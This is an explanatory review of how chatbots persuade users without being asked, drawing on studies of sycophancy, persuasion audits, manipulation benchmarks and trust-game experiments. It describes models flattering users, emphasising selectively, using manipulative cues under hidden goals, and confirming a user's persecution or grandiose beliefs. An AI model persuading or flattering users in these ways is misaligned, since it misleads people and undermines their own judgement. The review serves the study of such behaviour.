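# How off-the-shelf language models persuade without being asked: expressed trust in users, selective emphasis and personas

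## Persuasion without a request to persuade

A large language model is a program that developers train on a very large body of text and then train further to answer questions and follow instructions. Hundreds of millions of people each week use chatbots built on such models, such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Many of them want information or advice rather than an argument, but the answers can still change what they believe. *Spontaneous Persuasion* (Poungpeth, Clark and Mitra, 2026) introduced the term "spontaneous persuasion" for part of this influence, namely the appearance of persuasive techniques in a model's answer when neither the user nor the company running the service asked for persuasion.

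In an invented example, a woman who has worked at the same accounting firm for six years asks a chatbot whether she should leave for a small start-up. The chatbot replies: "You've obviously thought hard about this, and you know your situation better than anyone. Six years is a long time in one place, and people who stay after they've stopped learning often find the next move harder. A small company would give you a wider role and a say in how things are done. The pay is lower, so do look at your budget. Whatever you choose, I'm rooting for you."

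The opening sentence is an example of expressed trust, a term (not an established one) for a model's statements that the user is competent, sincere or the best judge. The middle of the reply shows selective emphasis. It first gives two reasons for leaving in some detail, later mentions the pay cut only as something to budget for, and omits the risk that the start-up fails. The cheering at the end and the friendly tone throughout belong to a persona, a consistent character with traits and a tone. Every statement in the reply may be true, and nobody told the model to favour leaving, yet an undecided reader might well end up leaning towards the start-up.

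### Attempts and effects

A persuasion attempt is text that argues for a position, or uses a technique that could change a belief, whether or not it does. Kowal, Timm and colleagues (2025), in *It's the Thought that Counts*, use a slightly narrower definition, in which the text must have an apparent goal of shaping, reinforcing or changing what someone believes or intends to do. They left success out of the definition because they were testing whether models would argue for things like joining a terrorist group. Nobody can ethically test such arguments on real people, and a message that fails with one reader may work on another. Their definition suits a model that has been told to persuade. It suits the job reply less well, because that reply clearly uses persuasive techniques but doesn't state a goal.

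A persuasive effect is a measured change in a person's belief or choice, compared with a control group. In a common design, people rate their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100, talk to the model, and rate the statement again. The effect is then

effect = (mean final rating after the persuasive conversation) − (mean final rating in the control group).

If the people who had the conversation finish at 61 on average and the control group finishes at 52, the effect is 9 percentage points. Subtracting the control group's average accounts for changes in ratings unrelated to the model, such as when people reconsider or use the scale a little differently the second time.

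An attempt to persuade and a persuasive effect can each occur without the other. A chatbot that gives five arguments for vaccination to a nurse who already rates her agreement at 100, the top of the scale, has tried to persuade her but cannot raise her rating. A man who asks what year a regulator withdrew a certain painkiller may throw away the packet in his cupboard after reading the answer, even though it argued for nothing. Researchers have measured something close to this second case. Yale University's *AI’s hidden bias* (2026) reports that summaries popular chatbots wrote in response to simple queries about historical events shifted readers' social and political opinions. *Relying on AI chatbots for historical facts can influence your political beliefs* (Dolan, 2026) reports that this can happen even when the information is accurate and the question neutral. A summary rarely contains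 as little as a date does, though, so some of the shift may come from wording that a strict reader would count as a persuasive technique.

### Who asks for the persuasion

Sometimes a person instructs the model to persuade, such as a campaign worker trying to win over a voter or a researcher setting up an experiment. Sometimes an operator, the company or developer that offers the model to the public, gives it a goal or a slant that persuasion would serve. In *A Crowdsourced Study of ChatBot Influence in Value-Driven Decision Making Scenarios* (Wise, Zhou and colleagues, 2025), 336 people decided whether to alter US defence spending with the help of either a neutral chatbot or one of two chatbots that framed the question in terms of particular values. The framing changed people's budget choices relative to the neutral version. Sometimes nobody asks for persuasion, as with the job reply.

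Users can seldom tell by looking whether a service is slanted. Operators put their instructions in a system prompt, text that the model receives before the user's first message and that the user normally does not see.

Even when nobody asks a model to persuade, its training shapes its answers. Developers first train a model on a large amount of text and then apply post-training, which covers all the later training that shapes its behaviour, including its manner with users. Fine-tuning is further training that changes a model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, and outsiders can do it too when a developer publishes the weights. An off-the-shelf model is a released model used with its weights unchanged, perhaps with a system prompt, so it has whatever habits its developer's post-training gave it, intended or not.

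An LLM judge is a language model that labels or scores another model's text. Researchers use LLM judges because tens of thousands of conversations are too many for a team to read. Careful researchers compare a sample of the judge's labels with labels from people.

### Sycophancy and what it leaves out

A language model is sycophantic when it agrees with, praises or spares the user more than the facts warrant. In ordinary English, sycophancy implies insincerity for personal gain, and *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models* (Batzner, Stocker and colleagues, 2025) notes that this older sense assumes a human with a motive. Definitions for models are based on behaviour instead. *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026) traces the popular definition to Mrinank Sharma and colleagues, who described sycophancy as a tendency to give answers that match the user's beliefs over truthful ones. Myra Cheng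 and colleagues later added social sycophancy, which *Claim Framing as a Driver of LLM Sycophancy* (2026) summarises as excessive preservation of the user's desired self-image. *PARROT* (2025) lists both open validation and accepting the user's framing of a problem among the behaviours that Cheng's test covers.

These definitions risk treating every kind remark as a fault. *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy* (2026) treats warmth, politeness and honest agreement as harmless on their own, but as sycophantic when support for the user displaces independent judgement or a correction that was due. A reply can be sycophantic in this sense without containing a false statement.

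In all of these versions, the model fits its answer to a belief, a preference or a flattering self-image that the user already has. The woman in the example had not said that she wanted to leave. A reply that makes her favour the start-up gives her a view she did not hold, and a test for sycophancy would have no stated opinion to compare the reply with. The same applies to people who ask a chatbot a neutral question about history.

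Sycophancy and persuasion overlap. Telling a user that she has "obviously thought hard" is sycophantic if her message gave no sign of it. Agreement can also persuade by strengthening a view that someone half held, which is why Kowal and colleagues' definition of persuasion includes reinforcing a belief as well as changing one.

### Two routes to a changed mind

*The Elaboration Likelihood Model of Persuasion* (Petty and Cacioppo, 1986) sets out the theory that this field borrows most often. In this theory, elaboration means the amount of thinking a person does about a message. People who are motivated and able to think it through take the central route and weigh the arguments. People who are tired, distracted or not very interested take the peripheral route and rely on cues, such as how likeable or expert the speaker seems. The theory predicts that changes of mind by the central route last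 longer, stand up better to counterarguments and have more effect on what people later do.

*Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind* (2026) points out that the theory describes how the target processes a message, so the same text can persuade by either the central or the peripheral route. The accountant may test the remark about people who have stopped learning against her own last two years, or she may skim the reply and keep the impression that somebody friendly and well informed thinks she should go. Expressed trust and a warm persona look like natural cues for the peripheral route. Selective emphasis is harder to classify, because a person can weigh carefully and still be weighing only what the reply presented. Poungpeth and colleagues place the persuasion in models' everyday answers mostly on the central route, because logic and evidence dominate the text. But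 since the route depends on the reader, they are inferring it from the wording, and they have not observed any readers.

*Understanding Persuasive Interactions between Generative Social Agents and Humans* (2026) describes a rival to the two-route account, the Unimodel, in which arguments and cues are both evidence and people draw inferences from them in the same way. The Persuasion Knowledge Model matters more for persuasion that nobody requested. As *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) explains it, people who recognise a message as an attempt to persuade them may resist or reinterpret it, and often start to examine its arguments. A user who came for advice has less reason to do so.

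### What models achieve under instruction

The best measurements of AI persuasion come from models explicitly told to persuade, and they are the natural comparison for persuasion nobody requested. The largest set is in *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, 2025). Across three experiments, 76,977 UK adults talked with one of 19 models about one of 707 political positions, for nine minutes on average. The researchers varied the model, its training, its instructions and what it knew about the person, and compared final opinions with those of a control group.

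Post-training made a large difference. In one method, a reward model (a second model that predicts how far a reply will shift opinion) picked the most promising of at least 12 candidate replies at every turn. This added 2.3 points to a baseline effect of 7.3 in open-source models, and made a small model that can run on a laptop about as persuasive as a much larger commercial one. It added only about 0.6 points to commercial models that their developers had already post-trained heavily. Ordinary post-training also mattered, though developers may not have had persuasion in mind. Two versions of OpenAI's GPT-4o, of the same size and released about seven months apart, differed by 3.5 points, more than the researchers' curve predicts from a hundredfold increase in training computation.

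Of eight prompting strategies, telling the model to supply facts and evidence worked best, with an effect of 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for simply telling it to be as persuasive as possible. Storytelling and other techniques from the psychology of persuasion were less effective, and moral reframing, which recasts a position in terms of the listener's own values, did worse than the simple instruction to persuade. Personalisation, or giving the model information about the person, added only 0.4 points on average.

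The successful conditions all had a high density of factual claims. Hackenburg and colleagues used GPT-4o to count checkable claims (its counts correlated at 0.87 with those of professional fact-checkers) and found that each additional claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. Accuracy tended to fall as density rose. When told to use information, the newer GPT-4o made accurate claims 62% of the time, compared with 78% under other prompts. The inaccuracy does not seem to cause the persuasion, since a model told to fabricate did no better than one that was not. *How do AI models persuade?*, a summary by AISI, the UK government institute that took part in the study, suggests that a model making more and more claims eventually runs out of reliable ones.

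A follow-up, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, June 2026), compared models with skilled people in four experiments. The 6,923 participants did not learn whether they were typing to a person or a machine. The human persuaders could win up to £1,000, except for the randomly selected lay people, whose best performers got £10.

| Human persuaders | Their effect (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
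|---|---|---|
| Random lay people | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Lay people who did best in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite competitive debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |

Debaters who then spent eight hours studying the AI that had beaten them still trailed it by 4.1 points. The AI's lead disappeared only when the researchers limited it to human speed and length, roughly 50 words every 90 seconds, which also cut its checkable claims from about 37 per conversation to about 12. This is consistent with the claim-density account but doesn't prove it, because the limit reduced length, speed and claims together. In the experiment on charitable giving, compared with a control group, people who talked with the AI gave about 21 pence more of a £1 bonus, and people who talked with a canvasser gave about 7 pence more.

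When Hackenburg and colleagues followed up with participants in September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations about policy, the AI's effect had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9. They could no longer detect an effect from the human persuaders, or any effect on a new decision to donate.

### Why the figures do not carry over

The models in these experiments had a fixed position to argue for and, in the contest with human experts, the best strategy that earlier work had found. The numbers therefore don't estimate what happens when somebody asks a chatbot about a job. Everyday answers have no assigned direction, so the same model might nudge one user towards leaving and another towards staying. Those effects would cancel out in an average over users but still matter to both of them. The mix of techniques also differs. Poungpeth and colleagues found that models told to persuade largely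 stopped inviting the user to reflect.

The setting was also unusual. Participants were taking paid surveys, and AISI cautions that it is unclear how far people would choose to have such long, fact-heavy political conversations on their own time. The topics were mostly public policy, where a model can easily supply facts the person doesn't know. The accountant already knows most of the facts about her own job, so a long series of factual claims may be less persuasive there, and a remark about her good judgement more so. This is a guess that the experiments on instructed persuasion do not test.

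The figures are not an upper limit, either. In a conversation of the same length, a model with no instruction to persuade should move people less than one that has it. But participants in these studies had one conversation, or a handful, while a regular user may have several a day for years, on subjects she raised herself and without being wary of persuasion. Hackenburg and colleagues leave open whether repeated conversations would sustain an effect or add to it.

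## How often ordinary answers use persuasive techniques

Researchers can count persuasion attempts by checking text against a list of techniques, without measuring anyone's beliefs. Poungpeth and colleagues did this in their 2026 audit of everyday answers and found at least one technique in 7,654 of 7,657 model turns (99.96%), where a turn is one reply within a conversation. This figure is easy to misread because it depends heavily on what counts as a technique.

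### How the audit worked

To get the questions, Poungpeth and colleagues took ten of the most upvoted posts from each of four Reddit forums (on mental health, marketing, politics and simple explanations of how things work) and condensed each into a one-sentence question. One was why gluten intolerance has become more common when people have eaten bread for thousands of years. Another was whether other people put off sleep to make the quiet of the night last longer.

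A language model then played the user. The researchers gave it one of 15 styles, such as asking factual questions, venting, correcting the other speaker or telling a personal story, and let it end the conversation once it had the information it wanted. The answers came from five models: GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Flash, DeepSeek V3 and Qwen3. Each combination ran once with no mention of persuasion and once with an instruction to answer persuasively and convince the user that the answer was correct. So there were

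40 questions × 15 styles × 5 models × 2 instructions = 6,000 conversations.

Gemini 2.5 Flash also served as the LLM judge. It labelled each reply with zero to three techniques from a taxonomy of 40 that Yi Zeng and colleagues published in a 2024 study of how people can persuade models to break their safety rules. For a human comparison, it labelled 372 of the most upvoted comments under the same Reddit posts.

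Many of the techniques are things a helpful friend does. *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (Wei, Desai and colleagues, 2026) uses an extended version of the list. It defines framing as emphasising the positive or negative side of information, encouragement as raising someone's confidence, affirmation as helping people realise their strengths, and reflective thinking as helping people examine their own reasons, for instance by asking questions. The paper sorts its list into 31 acceptable techniques and 11 unacceptable ones, such as threats and false information. The six techniques that Poungpeth and colleagues found most often are all in the acceptable group.

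### What the models and the Reddit users did

At least one technique appeared in 63.4% of the Reddit comments. The table shows the three techniques that can be fully compared. The figures marked ≈ come from adding or subtracting the differences that Poungpeth and colleagues report.

| Technique | Models, no persuasion instruction | Reddit comments | Models told to persuade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logical appeal | 68.9% | 22.6% | 77.4% |
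| Framing | 34.3% | ≈ 4.9% | ≈ 52.7% |
| Reflective thinking | ≈ 21.3% | ≈ 2.7% | 3.7% |

Reddit users appealed to negative emotions more often than the models did (by 10.3 percentage points) and cited the experience of non-experts more often (by 7.8 points). Only the Reddit users made threats. Both groups gave compliments about equally often, but the models used encouragement more often (by 9.1 points).

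The comparison slightly favors the Reddit users because Poungpeth and colleagues count per reply rather than per hundred words, and a longer text has more room for a technique. The models wrote long, polite replies, often with bullet points, while a popular comment under a political post may be a one-line joke.

The mix of persuasive techniques varied considerably by topic. Encouragement appeared in 53.1% of replies about mental health, compared with 19.6% overall. If the four topics contributed equal numbers of replies, the average for the other three was only about 8%. Affirmation, compliments and appeals to positive emotion were also more common in mental health replies, while logical appeals were less common. Poungpeth and colleagues call this shift arguably appropriate, since a person who writes that she can't face tomorrow may not want statistics. They also worry that so much reassurance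 could validate harmful beliefs or discourage people from seeking professional help, but counting techniques can't show whether it does.

The simulated user's style had less effect. Compliments rose by 16.4 points when the user told a personal story, and evidence rose by 11.8 points when the user asked for facts. Logical appeal remained the most common technique for every style.

The models also differed from each other in how they answered the same questions. Qwen3 appealed to positive emotions 11.1 points more often than the average and used affirmation 7.3 points more often. Claude Sonnet 4 relied more on logic and evidence, GPT-5 on framing, and Gemini 2.5 Flash on inviting reflection and restating what the user had said. Somebody with a personal problem will therefore probably get a more emotional answer from Qwen3 than from Claude Sonnet 4. Qwen3's mix of techniques was closest to that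 of the Reddit users, with a Jensen–Shannon divergence of 0.15 (0 means the distributions are identical), and Gemini 2.5 Flash's was furthest, at 0.22. Poungpeth and colleagues attribute the differences between models to the developers' training choices.

The instruction to persuade also described the model as an expert in simplifying complex information, so some of the rise in framing and the fall in reflective thinking may come from the expert role. The change in the mix of techniques is still more informative than the overall rate, which was already near 100% and could hardly rise.

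### When an explanation counts as persuasion

Poungpeth and colleagues caution that a message containing a technique is not necessarily persuasive. The difficulty is clearest with logical appeal, the most common label. For example, a pharmacy student who knows that nicotine patches ease cravings might ask how they do it. The answer "Nicotine patches ease cravings because they supply a low dose of nicotine without the smoke" explains the cause of something she already accepts. The same sentence is an argument when the reader is a smoker who doubts that patches work, because it gives him a reason to believe that they do.

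Whether the sentence is an explanation or an argument depends on what the reader already believes. That is not clear from the reply alone, though it is sometimes clear from an earlier message. In a simulated conversation, no real person asked the question, so there is no reader's belief to find out.

The judge's instructions treat doubtful cases as persuasion, including a truthful yes to a factual question. Poungpeth and colleagues gave Gemini, the judge, three labelled examples to follow. In one, a model explains step by step why nicotine replacement helps people stop smoking, and the label is logical appeal. In another, the reply "Yes, death due to smoking is tragically common" is labelled confirmation bias, which Wei and colleagues define as presenting information that confirms existing beliefs.

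Consistent with this reading, logical appeal was most frequent, at 82.0%, on questions from the forum where people ask for explanations. A good answer to why gluten intolerance has become more common, for example, has to give reasons. A rate near 100% therefore mostly shows that models give reasons, offer support and choose an angle, as most people would expect of a competent adviser.

This doesn't make explanations harmless, since a higher density of factual claims was associated with more persuasion in experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues. Wei and colleagues analysed 8,800 simulated trials in which a model acting as prosecutor tried to convince another acting as juror. Logical appeal was among the techniques associated with a larger change in the juror's belief.

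A stricter count could include a technique only when it favours one answer over another that the user might reasonably choose. The reply to the accountant in the earlier example would still qualify, because it gives her reasons to leave a job she might sensibly keep, but the sentence about patches would not when the student reads it. The rate would surely fall, though it is hard to guess by how much.

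Other researchers have faced the same problem and set different boundaries for what counts as persuasion. *Persuasion Index* (2026) includes evidence, specificity and logical cohesion among its 15 dimensions of persuasion, so a clearly organised encyclopedia article would presumably register on several of them. *How Much Does Persuasion Strategy Matter?* (2026) applies 41 persuasion strategies to conversations about donating to charity, and adds nine labels, such as greeting and acknowledgement, for turns that only keep the conversation going. Rational appeals make up 9.2% of the persuaders' turns. That figure cannot be compared directly with the much higher rate for chatbots answering questions about bread, because the subject, the length of the turns and the labelling rules all differ.

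### How far to trust the labels

Two expert annotators labelled 53 model replies and resolved their disagreements by discussion. Poungpeth and colleagues measured their agreement with kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance).

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Micro-averaged kappa, which pools all the decisions, was 0.847. Macro-averaged kappa, which gives each technique equal weight however rare, was 0.597. The annotators agreed well on common techniques but much less well on some rarer ones. On Reddit comments, both values were above 0.9.

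The judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, had an accuracy of 98.1% on the model replies, which on the usual reading means that at least one of its labels was right in 52 of the 53. Human experts using the same taxonomy also found techniques in almost every reply, so the near-universal rate is not simply the judge's mistake. The rates for single techniques are much less certain, because the judge's precision was only 58.3%. Roughly four in ten of its labels matched neither annotator, even though a match with either counted as correct.

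The limit of three labels adds to the uncertainty. If a long reply explains a treatment, quotes a statistic and puts a hopeful slant on it, those techniques take up all three labels, and a compliment in the first line may go uncounted. Models may therefore compliment people more often than Reddit users do, even though the measured rates are similar.

Another weakness is that the judge was one of the five models under audit. A model may rate its own style differently from that of its competitors, which could distort the comparison between models, but would hardly change an overall rate so close to the maximum. The choice of judge did affect the details in early trials, where GPT-5 mini found more techniques than the experts did and Gemini 2.5 Flash found fewer.

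Simulation is a bigger concern. The researchers reasonably avoided real users, partly to protect people from distressing conversations, but the answering models were also in an unusual position. Each received the conversation so far and an instruction to write what "AI" would say next. A model writing lines for a character called AI may respond slightly differently than it would to a person.

Some evidence suggests that simulation raises such counts. Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, found manipulative cues more often in simulated conversations than in those with real participants, probably because the simulated people behaved differently. But the cues they counted, such as appeals to fear and guilt, are rare in ordinary answers, so simulation may not inflate counts of logical appeal.

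Finally, all five models date from 2025 or earlier, and the differences between them suggest that new training could change the mix of techniques considerably.

### Why paraphrasing seemed to show the opposite

An earlier experiment seems to contradict the audit. *Measuring and Benchmarking Large Language Models' Capabilities to Generate Persuasive Language* (Pauli, Augenstein and Assent, 2024) found that models made texts less persuasive when asked only to paraphrase them.

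Pauli and colleagues started with short texts from sources rich in persuasion, including clickbait, propaganda in the news, presidential debates and appeals for charity. Language models rewrote the texts to sound more or less persuasive. For each of the 2,697 pairs of original and rewrite, three annotators chose the text with more persuasive language and rated the difference as marginal, moderate or heavy. The researchers converted these answers to a scale from −3 to 3, where a positive score means the original was more persuasive, and trained a small model to predict the annotators' average score.

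They then asked five models to paraphrase 200 new texts, with a system prompt that said only that the model was a helpful assistant. The average score was positive for all five. For Llama 3, Meta's model of the time, the predicted average was 0.77, and annotators who checked a batch of its paraphrases gave an average of 1.13, a little more than a marginal difference. (Some personas, such as a tabloid journalist, reversed the result.)

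Both findings can be true partly because Pauli and colleagues compared two texts, whereas Poungpeth and colleagues checked whether a technique was present at all. A model that turns a lurid headline into a mildly slanted one has reduced the persuasion, but the remaining slant would still count in the audit. The starting material also matters. Pauli and colleagues chose persuasive texts so that there would be something to reduce, and rewriting such a text in the flat style of a helpful assistant will probably make it less persuasive. A one-sentence question contains little persuasion to remove, and the model has to supply all the content of the answer.

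The studies differ most in how they define persuasion. Pauli and colleagues treat persuasive language as a rhetorical style, distinct from convincing people with evidence and logic, so they did not set out to measure logical appeals, the technique that later topped the audit. Suppose a model rewrites the headline "You won't BELIEVE what this patch does to your cravings" as the earlier sentence about a low dose of nicotine. Pauli's annotators would probably call the new version less persuasive, while Poungpeth's judge would probably label it a logical appeal. Together, the two studies suggest that models by default replace excitement with reasons. Whether that makes their answers more or less persuasive depends on whether giving reasons counts as persuasion.

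### Newer models and real conversations

No published study seems to have repeated the audit with real users. Many studies of persuasive language prompt models to persuade, even where the description suggests otherwise. Mieleszczenko-Kowszewicz, Bajcar and colleagues (2025), in *Mind What You Ask For*, present their baseline as showing the natural persuasive tendencies of 12 models, but the baseline prompt asks for arguments to change someone's mind. *Analysing Differences in Persuasive Language in LLM-Generated Text* (2026) covers 13 models and finds that, when users want a persuasive message, the models use more emotional language in messages to women and more direct language in messages to men.

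Studies of manipulation come closer to measuring how often ordinary answers use persuasive techniques, but they cover a much narrower range of techniques. Akbulut and colleagues had Gemini 3 Pro discuss public policy with people in the UK, the US and India, and checked its replies for eight manipulative cues, including appeals to fear, false promises and false urgency. At least one cue appeared in 30.3% of replies when they told the model to use such cues, and in 8.8% when they gave it only a hidden goal of winning the person over to one side. An ordinary chatbot has no such goal, so its rate may well be lower than 8.8%. *AI Watchdog* (2026) reports a higher figure from DarkBench, which tests for manipulative design patterns such as sycophancy and attempts to keep the user talking. These patterns appeared in about half of conversations across 14 models.

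*CogManip* (Yue, Yan and colleagues, 2026) provides data on 2026 models. It scored 13 models on 15 manipulation strategies, each from 0 to 10. Four models, including Gemini 3.1 Pro, averaged more than 30 points out of a possible 150. GPT-5.4 scored lower, although it ranks close to Gemini 3.1 Pro in general ability. Large differences between models evidently persisted after the 2025 generation. But the assistant had a hidden objective in every scenario, GPT-4o played the user, and another version of GPT-4o did the scoring, so the results don't measure how often models use these strategies in everyday conversations.

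The best evidence from real conversations concerns possible harm. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used privacy-preserving software to rate 1.5 million conversations on Claude.ai, Anthropic's consumer service. Two of the four researchers work at Anthropic. They looked for exchanges that could lead users to form false beliefs, make value judgements that were not really their own, or act against their values. The most common severe risk was that of false beliefs, which appeared in fewer than one conversation in a thousand.

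A reply like the one the accountant received would probably not appear in that count, since it contains no obvious falsehood and leaves the decision to her. In some severe cases, the model used emphatic, flattering language to confirm a user's belief in a persecution plot or claim to a grand spiritual identity. Rates were higher for relationships, lifestyle and health, which are close to the topics where Poungpeth and colleagues found the most encouragement. In a separate set of user-rated conversations, users gave a thumbs-up more often than average to those with a moderate or severe risk. A developer who relied on such ratings to find harmful persuasion could easily miss it, or even train the model to do more of it.

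## What it means for a model to express trust in a user

A model expresses trust in a user when it credits her with competence, sincerity or final authority on a question. Competence means knowledge or skill ("you clearly understand the risks"), and sincerity means honesty or good intentions ("I can tell you meant well"). Final authority means being the best judge of the answer. The chatbot in the earlier example credited the accountant with final authority when it told her that she knew her situation better than anyone.

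Such a statement can be true, since the accountant almost certainly knows more about her job than a chatbot does. Expressed trust is therefore sycophantic only when it exceeds what the facts support.

### Neighbouring behaviours

Expressing trust in a user differs from agreeing with them because it is about the person rather than a claim. A quick test is whether the sentence would still fit if the user held the opposite view. "You're right that the start-up is the better bet" would not, but "You know your situation best" fits whether the accountant wants to leave, wants to stay or has no idea. *Alignment Without Understanding* (Du, Xie and colleagues, 2025) describes AI sycophancy as mostly reactive, because it usually appears after the user has made an opinion or a feeling explicit, whereas a model can express trust before the user has revealed either.

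Praising a piece of work is also different from expressing trust in the person who made it. "Your cover letter is well organised" would be just as true if the accountant's sister had written the letter, whereas "You have a good sense of what employers want" is about the accountant herself and carries over to decisions that the model knows nothing about. Some evidence suggests that praise and agreement are also distinct inside models. *Authority Bias in Language Models* (Kumar and Chopra, 2026) cites work by Vennemeyer and colleagues, who could adjust sycophantic praise, sycophantic agreement and genuine agreement independently, but expressed trust was not one of the three.

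Warmth is a matter of tone, and a model can be warm without expressing trust in the user. "That sounds exhausting, and I'm glad you wrote" is warm but doesn't credit the user with anything, while "you'd know" is curt but credits the user with knowledge. We can't tell from either reply how much the user trusts the model. *Personalized to Persuade* (2026) measured people's emotional trust in a chatbot and their trust in its competence, and found that the chatbot's warmth had no significant effect on either.

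Expressed trust is most easily confused with respect for the user's right to decide. A doctor can say "it's your decision" to a patient who is refusing a treatment she badly needs, but would not tell her "you're the best judge of whether you need it", because that is a claim about the quality of her judgement. A model can also express trust in a user's judgement while taking the decision away from them. Sharma and colleagues, who studied conversations on Claude.ai, include a prompt that tells a model to take the user's side and say "you were right", but not to deflect with "that's for you to decide".

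### Five test cases

The replies below are invented.

| Situation | Reply | Expressed trust? |
|---|---|---|
| A mother says that her son's cough sounds different tonight. | "You hear him every night, so you'd notice a change before a doctor would. Tell the doctor about it." | Yes, in her competence, and accurately |
| A tenant pastes in his lease and misreads the clause on repairs. | "You know your lease better than I do, so I'd go with your reading." | Yes, in his final authority, as a way of avoiding disagreement |
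| A man asks whether a text to his sister was rude. | "I'm sure you meant it kindly, but most people would read it as a threat." | Yes, in his sincerity, together with disagreement |
| A student shares an essay. | "The argument is clear, and the second paragraph is excellent." | No, this is praise of her work |
| A woman plans to put her savings into one company's shares. | "It's your money and your choice, but I think this is a mistake." | No, this respects her right to decide |

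The mother has evidence that the chatbot lacks, and the chatbot tells her to share it with the doctor. The tenant may know all about his flat, but he has misread the clause, which is in the conversation for the model to explain. Instead, the model gives his supposed expertise as a reason not to correct him.

Personal decisions are harder to classify. *LLMs as Oracles* (2026) points out that questions such as whether to leave a relationship or change career have no universally agreed answer, and depend on the user's values and on a personal context that keeps changing. Telling the user "you know best" about such questions is often partly accurate. But a woman can remember every word of an argument with her husband and still misjudge what he meant. The accountant knows her current job well but may know very little about the start-up's finances. The compliment is true of her current job, but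 it could easily make her feel qualified to judge the start-up as well.

These distinctions make existing measurements difficult to use. In *The AI's Poker Face*, Frantzi, Hogan and colleagues (2026) had a model label spoken conversations for "validation", which they define as agreement in enthusiastic or superlative language that praises the user's insight. This label combines agreement with a compliment to the person. Poungpeth and colleagues counted affirmation and complimenting in everyday answers, but these are also broader than expressed trust, so their rates can't be used to estimate how often models express trust.

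### Saying and doing

A model shows behavioural trust when it relies on a person, for example by accepting a claim without checking it. It can do this without saying that it trusts the person, as it may in a jailbreak, where someone with bad intentions gets a model to follow instructions despite its safeguards. Wu, Liu and Oktar (2025) point to jailbreaks in suggesting that language models may have difficulty staying vigilant about people's motives. A model can also express trust without acting on it. For example, a bank's chatbot could tell a customer "of course we believe you" and then ask for identification.

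Economists measure behavioural trust with the trust game, and researchers now give it to language models. In one version, the model starts with $10 and chooses a whole number of dollars, *s*, to send to another player. The experimenters triple that amount. The other player then returns some amount, *r*, which can be nothing. The final balances are:

model = 10 − *s* + *r*

other player = 3*s* − *r*

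If the model sends $4, the other player receives $12. If that player returns $5, the model finishes with $11 and the other player with $7. If the player returns nothing, the model has $6. The model gains by sending money only if the other player returns more than the model sent, so the amount sent roughly indicates how far the model relies on the other player. The indication is rough because a generous player might send money without expecting any back.

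In *Social Priors*, Kumar, Eilender and Anderson (2026) used this game to test whether what a model has read about users changes how it treats people. They started with 1,625 scenarios based on published reports of how people use AI. For each, another language model wrote matching documents, such as news articles and forum threads, that differed only in the motive they gave users. In one scenario, a researcher uses an AI assistant to review the literature. In the prosocial version, researchers do this to make findings accessible to peers and practitioners for the public's benefit. In the antisocial version, they do it to leave out contrary evidence and mislead funders. A third version describes people pursuing legitimate personal goals, and a fourth describes people simply finishing a task.

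The researchers then fine-tuned separate copies of Qwen3-32B, an open-weight model from Alibaba, on about 12,000 documents of each type. In the trust game, the other player was a description, sometimes with a record of past exchanges. In a comparison condition, they told the model that a random device would decide how much came back. The table shows the average amount sent when the record covered ten exchanges.

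| Who decides the return | Record | Sent after prosocial training | Sent after antisocial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| A person | Generous | ≈ $8.6 | $7.3 |
| A user of AI assistants | Generous | ≈ $8.6 | $3.7 |
| A person | Exploitative | $4.3 | $0.08 |
| A random device | Generous | $8.9 | $9.0 |
| A random device | Exploitative | $5.4 | $7.2 |

The effect of antisocial training depended on the recipient. Compared with the prosocial model, the antisocial model sent about as much to a device with a generous record, but less than half as much to an AI user with the same record. The prosocial model's behaviour was not ideal either. It sent a person $4.3 after ten exploitative exchanges, but nothing after three.

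The models' statements did not always match their behavior. When Kumar and colleagues asked how much an AI user with a generous record would return if the model sent all $10, both versions predicted about $15, yet one sent that user more than twice as much as the other. Antisocial training also lowered scores on a questionnaire about trusting people, but the antisocial model sent more to strangers with no record than the original Qwen model did.

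The models differed most clearly in how they described users' intentions. The antisocial model labelled the intent behind benign requests as negative in 78% of cases, while every other version did so in at most 2%. Despite this, its average assistance score on benign requests was only slightly lower than the original model's (0.79 compared with 0.87), and it helped with malicious requests more than the original did (0.27 compared with 0.03).

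The antisocial model was also the least sycophantic. On 300 requests for advice, it scored lowest for validating the user, hedging instead of giving a clear answer, and accepting the user's framing of the problem. One user asked whether it would be wrong not to help their husband negotiate a cheaper car repair. The original model described someone who felt unappreciated and wanted balance, while the antisocial model described someone using the repair for "emotional leverage". A low sycophancy score can come from groundless suspicion as well as sound judgement, so making models trust users less would be a poor way to reduce sycophancy.

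Most of the main results also appeared in a second model, OLMo-3.1-32B, but some details differed. The prosocial version of OLMo, unlike Qwen's, sent more than the antisocial version to a device with an exploitative record. The bigger limitation here is that these were fine-tuned models playing simulated games, and nobody counted how often they told users "you know best". Off-the-shelf models probably resemble neither extreme. In an exploratory survey by Kumar and colleagues, every leading model they asked attributed the largest share of AI use to people legitimately pursuing their own goals.

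### Where expressed trust may come from

Models may express trust in users because of preference training, in which developers collect people's judgements of which replies are better and train the model to produce more replies like those. Du and colleagues attribute AI sycophancy to training data, training objectives and design choices that favour agreement over criticism. If raters slightly prefer replies that credit them with good judgement, training could make such replies common without anybody intending it. The thumbs-up ratings that Sharma and colleagues analysed support the idea that people rate replies on more than the quality of the advice. They don't show that raters like expressed trust, and some may find "you know best" an irritating way to avoid a question.

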